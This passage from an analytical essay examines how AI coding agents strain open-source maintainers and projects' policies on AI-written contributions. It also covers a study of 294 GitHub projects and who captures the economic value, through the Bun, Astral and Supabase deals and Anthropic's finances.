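| Ghostty | A maintainer must vouch for new contributors, who must understand any AI-written code they send |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) | By invitation only |
| tldraw | None accepted, but bug reports are welcome |
| Ladybird (web browser) | None accepted |

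*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller et al., 2026) describes the Linux rule, which makes one person responsible for each change without restricting who may submit one. Linux also moved duplicate AI-written security reports off its private mailing list. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026) reports the Rust ban. Both rules depend on contributors being honest about how they work. One maintainer told Afroz and colleagues that language models are "very poor at detecting other LLMs".

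Ghostty requires more before anyone reviews code. Its contribution guide requires newcomers to explain in their own words what they want to change and why, and they can send code once a maintainer approves. Willison adds that Vouch, the system Hashimoto built for this, also lets projects "denounce" very bad users to block them. A newcomer could have an AI write the explanation, but will probably give that away if they can't discuss it.

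OpenAI sells coding agents, yet it stopped accepting uninvited changes to Codex in January. CodeNote's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* says OpenAI blamed the human effort that review requires. Ladybird went furthest in June, when Kling (2026) announced in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* that only maintainers would introduce code. The Stack's *Cult browser project cuts off community committers* reports that he also ruled out sending patches by email or through forks. A large patch used to suggest good faith because it took effort. Kling, quoted by Willison (2026), says this is no longer true, and that whoever adds code to a browser must answer for what it does.

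tldraw's reason would apply even if every submission were good. In tldraw's *Stay away from my trash*, its founder, Steve Ruiz, says that he and his team write code with AI, and asks why he would want outsiders to do the easy part. AlternativeTo's *tldraw pauses external contributions, citing rise in low-quality AI code* described the ban as temporary, until GitHub gave projects better controls. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) announced in February that projects could now limit or switch off pull requests, but in July Learner, in *After the vibe-code revolution, who's going to pick up the garbage*, still described tldraw as closed to outside code.

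Some projects that still take pull requests now use them mainly as suggestions. Latent Space's *PR not welcome* describes a process at Vercel in which agents reproduce the reported bug, write a fix and review it before a person merges it, so the outsider's code matters less than their description of the problem.

### A study of 294 projects

These cases come from projects that complained. Afroz and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a larger sample. They first drew hypotheses from 12 blog posts, 24 Reddit threads and 13 discussions on a mailing list for open-source mentors. They then tested the hypotheses on 294 popular GitHub projects and published the results in July 2026. Each project had at least 5,000 stars and 100 contributions a year and came from a directory of projects that welcome newcomers. The data run from January 2023 to December 2025 and contain 1,224,374 pull requests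 and 822,133 issues (bug reports and requests), excluding those from known bots.

They used a Bayesian structural time series model, which estimates a metric's normal level and week-to-week variation from past data and forecasts what would have happened if nothing had changed. They fitted it to data from 2023 and 2024 and compared its forecast for 2025 with what happened.

| 2025 compared with the forecast | Everyone | Returning contributors | One-time contributors |
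|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | +6.80% | +6.91% | +5.84% |
| Share of pull requests merged | −1.06% | −3.45% | −18.18% |
| Issues opened | −8.12% | −12.40% | +4.00% (could be chance) |
| Share of issues completed | −3.40% | −8.09% | −10.30% |

One-time contributors are people who sent exactly one pull request or issue to a project. The 18.18 percent fall is relative to the forecast. Projects merged about 41 percent of these people's pull requests, compared with a forecast of about 50 percent. The gap is nearly three times the usual weekly variation, which makes it the study's strongest result.

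Words like "flood" greatly overstate the rise in volume. The 294 projects together received about 520 more pull requests a week than forecast, or fewer than two each. Returning contributors sent about 497 of them, and one-time contributors sent about 25, or about one per project every twelve weeks. Pull requests to Kibana, Elastic's data-display program, rose from 364 a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025, an increase equal to about a third of the whole excess. Elastic's own staff presumably wrote many of those, so part of the rise may come from employees working faster.

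The averages may hide a few projects that received far more than their share. The data also end in December 2025, just before most of the new rules.

### What the study can't show

Afroz and colleagues did not observe who used AI. They chose 2025 as the turning point because complaints converged that year and AI coding tools had become routine, so anything else that changed in 2025 would look like an effect of AI. They had no comparison group of projects without AI, and they say the results don't rule out other causes.

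The researchers checked the method by pretending that the change had come in January 2024. It correctly found no effect on pull requests, but it did find one on issues, which means the issue figures were already shifting before 2025. The fall in completed issues may also simply reflect time, since an issue from 2023 had years to be closed and one from December 2025 had only months. Unless the researchers gave every issue the same amount of time, which the paper doesn't mention, recent issues would look less complete even if AI had no effect.

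The merge figures are also somewhat inconsistent. The overall share fell by less than the share for either group, although the mix of the two groups barely changed. Forecasting each series separately can produce this mismatch, so the 1.06 percent is too small to rely on. The drop for one-time contributors is large enough to rely on despite this.

### What maintainers would do about it

Afroz and colleagues also interviewed 11 maintainers, whom they found through their own contacts and referrals. They drew 11 ways to cope from the interviews, then asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one.

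| Measure | Likely to adopt it |
|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests | 73% |
| Closing suspicious submissions without review | 71% |
| Checking that contributors understand their code | 67% |
| Requiring people to disclose AI use | 63% |
| Asking contributors to explain their plans before review | 62% |
| Fitting the AI policy to the project's mission | 60% |
| Flagging risky submissions by signs such as account age | 58% |
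| Using AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% |
| Judging the contributor's intent before the code | 43% |
| Requiring verified identity or an endorsement | 39% |
| Sharing the sorting work among more people | 34% |

Most respondents prefer measures that take little of maintainers' time. Endorsement, the idea behind Ghostty's rule, ranked second to last. The survey covers only what people expect to do, and nobody tested whether any of the measures works. Afroz and colleagues worry that the quick ones will turn away beginners whose first attempts are rough, and that a project could look healthy for years while it loses its future maintainers. They suggest asking contributors to explain what they tried and why, which is easy for someone who did the work.

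### Copilot and the work of experienced developers

GitHub Copilot's 2021 preview supported only some programming languages, so earlier researchers could compare projects with and without AI help, as Batikas did. Yeverechyahu and co-authors (2024) found that code contributions rose with Copilot but shifted toward routine, incremental changes. Song and co-authors (2024) found that projects using Copilot produced more code but needed more time to coordinate and integrate it. These studies are now dated, because Copilot could not yet carry out whole tasks.

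Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, applied the same split between languages to Microsoft-owned open-source projects. They measured how much activity changed after the preview in projects with supported languages, and subtracted the change in the other projects. This removes any trend that affected both groups equally.

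Projects with supported languages produced more code, but reviewers asked for 2.4 percent more rework. Among the least active contributors, commits (saved changes) rose by 43.5 percent and pull requests by 17.7 percent. Core developers reviewed 6.5 percent more code and made 19 percent fewer commits of their own.

The title overstates the finding. Reviewing is also productive work, and the study shows that experienced developers spent more of their effort on it, not that they achieved less in total. All the projects belonged to one company, which presumably paid many of the core developers, so volunteers might have reacted differently. A volunteer with only a few spare hours a week can't work longer to make up for extra reviewing and may stop contributing. A later study by Hoffmann and co-authors (2025) found that developers with access to Copilot spent more time on coding and less on managing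 projects, so the extra burden doesn't fall on everyone who uses the tool.

A project's output can rise while its maintainers lose time, because the person who saves effort with AI is usually not the person who reviews the result. Afroz and colleagues found that the share of accepted changes fell by 18.18 percent among one-time contributors, which means maintainers had to review 22 percent more submissions for each one they accepted. Among returning contributors, submissions rose by 6.91 percent, but accepted changes rose by only about 3 percent. The project still gained code, but reviewers had to read more than two extra submissions for each extra one accepted.

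AI can also make contributions harder to review. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, told Learner that language models tend to change parts of a file unrelated to the problem, which makes each review more tedious. A mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues said that beginners' mistakes used to show what had confused them, but AI now hides those gaps. Michels and colleagues cite tracking data from development teams in which time spent on review rose by 441 percent. The much smaller figure in the Copilot study, 6.5 percent, measures something different.

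### Fixes that users keep to themselves

Some changes never reach the project. Stormy Peters, who has advised companies on open source, asks in Stormy's Corner who will send improvements back once AI writes a separate solution for each user. Peters once helped a large software company that had found more than 70 copies of one open-source project in its code. The licence allowed this, but the company had no easy way to fix every copy if someone found a flaw in the original.

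Agents could also remove a financial reason for contributing. A company with 86 private versions that each take 60 hours to update, the averages in the Linux Foundation's survey, spends 5,160 hours updating them all for a new release. It saves that time if its changes are accepted into the original. If an agent did each update in six hours, contributing would save a tenth as much time, and keeping the changes private would avoid the wait for an overloaded maintainer. A private copy that an agent patches every night, as Crawshaw recommends, may then be cheaper.

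Nobody knows how often this happens, because a private fix leaves no public trace. Returning contributors in the 294 projects opened 12.4 percent fewer issues than forecast, which would fit users solving problems on their own, but this is one of the figures that failed the check. Ivar Grimstad (2026), in *Will AI Kill Open Source?* on the Eclipse Foundation's blog, expects developers to keep using proven libraries, arguing that they have no reason to let AI rewrite what already works. His argument is about replacing libraries, though, and someone can keep using a library without ever sending back a fix.

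Two people have published AI rewrites of curl in Rust. One of them claims to have spent $8,600. In a little more than three weeks, agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. Over the same period, the original project merged more than 300 changes, including about 200 bug fixes that the rewrites lack. Stenberg thinks curl's community and pace of development protect it from such competitors, but he accepts that a copier could convert curl's changes automatically, at about 11 a day. Cloudflare already uses agents to follow Next.js this way. Such a copy would still depend on people contributing to curl.

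### Newcomers, paid staff and future maintainers

The evidence shows that newcomers have made more attempts to contribute but, until the end of 2025, had fewer successes. Curl still attracts newcomers, and 29 of the 43 people who wrote code for version 8.22.0 were new to the project. But curl is one project with unusually good automated checks, and this count doesn't show how many of the newcomers will return.

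Ruiz told Learner that it matters whether contributors return because newcomers used to learn the project while working on it and might eventually become trusted maintainers. Someone who points an agent at the code may learn very little, so accepting the change doesn't bring the project closer to having another maintainer. Van Rossum adds that long before AI, people sent trivial changes, such as spellchecker fixes to the documentation, to put Python on their CVs.

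None of these studies counts new maintainers, and a count for 2025 would probably come too early, since becoming a maintainer takes years. Mentors do report that several groups within Python took the year off from mentoring because of burnout. The data on paid contributors are also limited. Afroz and colleagues did not separate employees from volunteers, and the Linux Foundation's survey gives the number of organisations that contributed in 2025 but not whether it is rising.

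### How like a closed firm?

A company such as Adobe never has to consider code from strangers because it hires its programmers. Someone must still review their work, but the reviewer is paid and the author is a colleague who will probably be there when the code breaks. Ladybird and tldraw now produce software much as closed firms do, with a small, known team that uses AI and takes no code from anyone else.

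Still, unlike Cal.com, they publish everything they write, so a contributor they turn away can build a separate version. The arrangement is also older than coding agents. CodeNote reports that Ladybird's defenders pointed to SQLite, a widely used database that has long accepted bug reports but tightly restricted who can contribute code.

It is unclear how many projects have stopped accepting outside code, and the well-known cases may be exceptions. Afroz and colleagues left out projects that had switched off pull requests, and a complete ban on outside code is not among the 11 measures they asked about.

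Refusing code wouldn't have solved curl's problem, because outsiders would still have found real security flaws. A closed-source firm also faces such flaws, but it can assign paid staff to fix them. curl has no such staff, so it asked for more outside help. Since 26 October, people have had to report its less serious flaws in public, where anyone can comment or propose a fix. Attackers can read the reports too, but Stenberg accepts that risk because these flaws do limited damage.

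## Bun, Astral and Supabase: who gains the value

While curl was asking outsiders for more help, AI companies sought to hire the whole teams behind two other open-source projects. Anthropic bought the company behind Bun, the JavaScript runtime that Jarred Sumner later ported to Rust, and OpenAI agreed to buy Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers. Supabase, which runs databases for other people's applications, stayed independent but sold shares at a valuation above $10 billion. Anyone may copy all three companies' open-source code for free, so the buyers and investors must have been paying for something else.

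| | Bun | Astral | Supabase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal | Anthropic bought the company | OpenAI agreed to buy the company | Investors bought shares |
| Date | 2 December 2025 | 19 March 2026 | 4 June 2026 |
| Price | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | $500 million, at a valuation of $10.5 billion |
| Revenue at the time | None | No visible source | About $170 million a year (estimate) |
| Code afterwards | Still under the MIT licence | OpenAI plans to go on supporting it | Still open source |

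### What Anthropic and OpenAI wanted

Bun had raised $26 million from investors and earned nothing. Sumner wrote in Bun's announcement that the company had enough money for more than four years, and that downloads had passed 7.2 million a month. The team had always said it would eventually make money by selling hosting. Anthropic had a more immediate interest in Bun because it ships Claude Code to millions of users as a Bun program. "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks," Sumner wrote. Bun was Anthropic's first acquisition, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic makes first acquisition with purchase of Bun to accelerate Claude Code* (2025).

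Bleasel points out that Anthropic could have copied Bun's code for free and concludes that it "paid for the people". That explains most of the purchase. For several months, though, the account with the most merged changes in Bun's repository had belonged to a Claude Code bot, so Anthropic presumably wanted the team more for its judgement than for its ability to write code. Buying the company also gave Anthropic control of the project's name and repository, which copying the code would not have done. Similar control over chardet's name let Blanchard put a new program on users' machines through a routine update.

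The purchase also removed two risks. Bun's developers were already prioritizing problems that the Claude Code team reported, but the start-up needed income and might have shifted its attention to hosting. Sumner had also held similar talks with many of Anthropic's competitors, and one of them might have bought Bun instead.

Astral's tools handle tasks that Python programmers repeat all day. uv installs the packages a program needs, Ruff finds common mistakes and tidies the layout, and ty catches errors such as adding a number to a name. A coding agent can run these tools after every change, so making them faster speeds up the agent. OpenAI (2026) said it would bring the tools closer to Codex, which had more than 2 million weekly users in March, three times as many as at the start of the year. Astral reported hundreds of millions of downloads a month. But in the Python forum thread *OpenAI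 to acquire Astral*, one developer admitted to having wondered several times how Astral planned to make money.

Astral's deal with OpenAI needed regulators' approval. Neither company appears to have announced that the deal closed, and Astral's home page still links to the March announcement with the words "Astral to join OpenAI".

The same developer questioned whether Python should depend on tools from companies that anyone can buy. Willison (2026), in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, was less worried because the permissive licences let users fork the tools and move on in the worst case. Another participant in *OpenAI to acquire Astral* replied, in effect, that no fork could match the paid hours Astral puts in. Both are right, since a fork would probably keep uv working but few volunteers could develop it at the same speed.

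In November OpenAI agreed to buy Pierre, whose open-source libraries already displayed files and code changes in the Codex app. So Anthropic and OpenAI are buying the makers of tools that their own agents use. These deals offer little to projects those agents don't use. curl is in far more products than Bun, but nobody owns it, so an AI company that depends on it has nothing to buy.

### Supabase and its disposable databases

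Supabase's product is built on PostgreSQL, or Postgres, a free database program. The paid service adds user logins, backups and scheduled tasks (Deutscher, 2026, *Database startup Supabase raises $150M, acquires Turso*), and Supabase keeps it all running. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led the June investment, joined by the payments company Stripe and Salesforce's investment arm. GIC led a further $150 million investment in October, when Supabase agreed to buy another database firm, Turso.

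Supabase's chief executive, Paul Copplestone, said in *Announcing Multigres to scale Postgres for the largest workloads on the planet* (2026) that the number of databases had risen 600 percent in a year and that Claude Code had been the largest contributor since January. Estimates of the share of new databases that come from AI range from about 60 percent (Knight, *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*, 2026) to about 70 percent (Sacra, *Supabase*).

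These figures rest on a loose definition. A commenter under *Supabase raises $500M in Series F at a $10B valuation* quotes Supabase's announcement as counting databases launched by "some sort of AI tool". That would include app builders such as Lovable, which comes with Supabase built in. Lovable's managers, not an AI agent, chose Supabase for those customers. Claude Code has more freedom to choose, but Supabase worked to be chosen there too. Georgian, a Supabase investor, mentions the company's role as a design partner for Anthropic's plug-in directory.

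Supabase's revenue has grown more slowly than its number of databases. Sacra estimates that Supabase went from about 8 million databases to 50 million in a year, while annualised revenue rose from $101 million at the end of 2025 to $251 million at the end of October. The latest figures work out to about $5 a year per database, while the cheapest paid plan costs $300 a year. Revenue per database has probably fallen by about half. Harold Giménez, who runs Supabase's product and technology, told Knight's colleagues that agents launch quick workloads and may abandon them.

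Turso is meant to make abandoned databases cheap to host. Copplestone explains that one Turso server can manage millions of small databases, loading each when someone needs it and suspending it afterwards. An application that grows can move to Postgres. Investors valued Supabase at $10.5 billion, about 62 times its annualised revenue, so they were mostly betting that enough of today's experiments will become applications with paying owners.

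### Do AI developers keep what they charge?

Some people think AI developers gain most because every copy, port and private tool, whoever ends up using it, takes tokens that those developers sell. When Anthropic announced its purchase of Bun, it said Claude Code had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue six months after its general release. By February that figure had passed $2.5 billion, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, who calls Claude Code the biggest driver of the company's growth.

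In October Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, apparently for the first half of 2026. The loss is a poor measure of the business. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Anthropic had to revalue notes that investors could exchange for shares because its share value had risen, and that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the half-year. Sacra puts net revenue retention at about 900 percent, which means that a given group of customers spent about nine times as much as it had a year earlier.

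AI developers keep less of each dollar than software vendors do. Before Anthropic's filing became public, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) used data on the company's computing to estimate its second-quarter gross margin at about 44 percent. De Valk's figure for firms that rent out software was 77 percent. So when a customer moves $100 from a software subscription to Claude, the money left after direct costs falls from about $77 to $44. Most of the difference probably goes to suppliers of computing, to whom Anthropic has also made large commitments. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, attaches a "$441 billion asterisk" to the business because of its commitments, and Mowshowitz puts the compute commitments alone at roughly $800 billion.

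Competition could reduce the margin further. PitchBook calculated that a margin below 35 percent would cut Anthropic's fair value by 70 to 81 percent. Some of the competition comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Early ones built for coding agents include Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, both from July 2025. Because developers can't withdraw downloaded copies, these models also offer a way around limits on cloning like those in Claude Code.

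The Bun port shows which jobs are most likely to move to cheaper models. Willison reports that it used 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 690 million of output, and 72 billion of input already processed and stored. Anthropic has usually charged a tenth of the normal input price for stored input and five times that price for output. At those rates, the $165,000 bill works out to about $10 per million tokens of new input. One engineer's pay for the 11 days would be about $6,000, at the $200,000 a year assumed earlier for ArtCraft's staff.

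Suppose a cheaper model charges a tenth as much per token but needs twice as many tokens and four times as long. The tokens would cost $33,000 and the engineer $24,000, for a total of $57,000 instead of $171,000. For everyday work, the better model is worth its higher price. If it uses $2 of tokens and saves a programmer ten minutes, worth about $16, then a model that costs 20 cents but saves only five minutes is worse value.

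Large rewrites also tend to come with tests, which show whether the result works no matter which model wrote it. The claim that "AI developers charge for every rewrite" is therefore weakest for large rewrites.

The cheaper model must still be able to finish the job. Earlier models failed for months at the TypeScript port that a newer one completed in two weeks. The British study that Kimmich and John cite found that open-weight models were four or five months behind closed ones on security tasks. If the gap is the same in programming, and the length of task that agents can handle doubles every 129 days, as Malo and colleagues measured, the best open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones can. An AI developer could then charge a high price for a newly possible rewrite for a few months, until rivals could do it for less.

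Anthropic's accounts show no sign yet of customers leaving in large numbers. Its growth slowed in the third quarter, though Mowshowitz believes it has probably picked up again.

### Hosts, and the companies that hold the data

Cheap models would help hosts, because a program needs a server no matter which model wrote it. Agents also tend to choose a hosted service over setting up their own. Bleasel notes that agents could now install most open-source applications, but somebody would still have to keep those applications running. By June, agents were starting more than half of all deployments on Vercel, according to Sacra. Supabase's founders report that nearly every customer who arrives through an agent ends up with a working database, while many people who sign up by themselves give up during setup.

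Company security staff add to the pull toward a single platform. Sales and HR employees now build applications that used to need engineers, and Giménez argues in Knight's article that security chiefs should have everyone build on the same platform. Supabase would like to be that platform, but the reasoning is sound for any large company because a security team can monitor one host more easily than twenty.

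This position is vulnerable because other companies control the default. Lovable or Anthropic could steer customers to a different database, or demand a share of the income for not doing so. Supabase also faces growing competition. Databricks, a data-management company, bought a maker of small embeddable Postgres databases in August, and Vercel has expanded from hosting websites into the server side of applications. Supabase is expanding from databases into hosting, with a service that runs applications next to their databases. Agents also make it easier for customers to leave, as Cloudflare's instructions for moving Next.js sites show. Hosts will probably handle much more software, but this doesn't guarantee that they can charge higher prices.

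Salesforce's results suggest that customers' records and an existing sales force still protect established software companies. Supabase's history suggests that the records matter more. According to Contrary Research, Supabase hosted eight databases in April 2020. Its main rival, Firebase, belonged to Google and had far better distribution. Supabase still grew from 3 million registered users to 13 million in the past year, largely because coding tools brought them in. Those users were mostly starting new applications and had no old data to move. But a sales department with ten years of customer history in Salesforce would find that history just as hard to reorganise even if an agent wrote a good substitute.

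Where people start their work also matters, and AI companies increasingly control it. If employees come to do most of their work through Claude or ChatGPT, Salesforce may keep the records but lose direct contact with its customers, much as Tailwind Labs did. Salesforce's investment in Supabase also gives it a small stake in the new applications.

### Users and prices

Any value that vendors, hosts and AI developers can't keep should reach users through lower prices. Coding has become much cheaper, and ArtCraft's image editor is free. Bun and uv were already free, and their users now have, or hope to have, a richer company employing the tools' developers.

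Subscription prices have shown little sign of falling so far, and users who build their own tools still pay for tokens and upkeep. In the model by Koren and colleagues, users can end up worse off because maintainers publish fewer packages. For now, the users who have clearly gained are those with needs simple enough for a free copy and developers who write code with agents.

### Jobs for some maintainers

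Supabase has hired open-source developers since its beginnings. Contrary Research reports that when someone in Supabase's community builds something popular enough, the company tries to recruit them. It hired Sugu Sougoumarane, who co-created Vitess, to build Multigres, a similar open-source system for very large Postgres databases (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Glauber Costa and Pekka Enberg of Turso are also joining Supabase. Sumner's team joined Anthropic as a group.

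These are good outcomes for a small number of people. Bun had a team of 14 after its 2023 funding round, according to its announcement. Investors usually recover their money first when a company is sold, so the founders and staff of a start-up that had raised $26 million may have received much less than the purchase price, whatever it was. Employers also decide what the maintainers work on. Bun promises to remain a general-purpose tool, and Anthropic, its new owner, has good reason to keep it excellent for Claude Code, but users who need something else now depend on Anthropic having similar needs.

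### What flows back to open source

Most support for open source is labour. The 2024 survey extrapolated its estimate of $7.7 billion a year from about 500 organisations, which reported contributing a total of $1.7 billion. About 86 percent of the $7.7 billion was labour, which leaves roughly $1.1 billion in money. The survey predates today's coding agents, so it can't show whether companies have since cut back.

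AI developers gave much smaller sums in 2026. In January, Anthropic pledged $1.5 million over two years to the Python Software Foundation, the charity behind Python. In April, with Project Glasswing, it donated $4 million to open-source security programmes and the Apache Software Foundation. The two total $5.5 million, or about 0.03 percent of the revenue in its October filing. Google's AI Studio sponsors Tailwind CSS, but the amount doesn't seem to be public. Supabase has paid out more than $1 million in total through Open Collective, which handles donations to projects, according to a Product Hunt commenter who contributes to Supabase.

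Other schemes don't depend on AI companies. The Open Source Pledge, which began at Whitacre's employer, Sentry, asks each firm to pay maintainers $2,000 a year for every developer it employs. Germany's government pays for work on shared components through its Sovereign Tech Agency, which gave the Gnome desktop project €1 million in 2023. Koren and colleagues want payments tied to how often agents use each package, but no AI company appears to have adopted this model.

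Nobody has measured what maintainers as a group have lost. Even the best-known loss, Tailwind's, has no published dollar figure, because Wathan gave the fall in revenue as a percentage. The survey and the economists' model together give a very rough upper figure. Suppose the $7.7 billion is half of what maintainers receive, and the other half depends on direct engagement. If 70 percent of users went through agents and gave nothing back, maintainers would lose 70 percent of that second half, or $5.4 billion a year, about a thousand times Anthropic's donations. Much of the second half is reputation, which has no cash price, and the 70 percent is an assumption. But even a loss a hundred times smaller, $54 million a year, would be about ten times the donations.

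These sums are large for a single project. $5.5 million would employ 27 people for a year at $200,000 each; by comparison, Tailwind laid off three engineers. But Anthropic gave the money mainly for security, which helps foundations whose projects face a stream of AI-found flaws but not a company like Tailwind Labs, which lost its customers.
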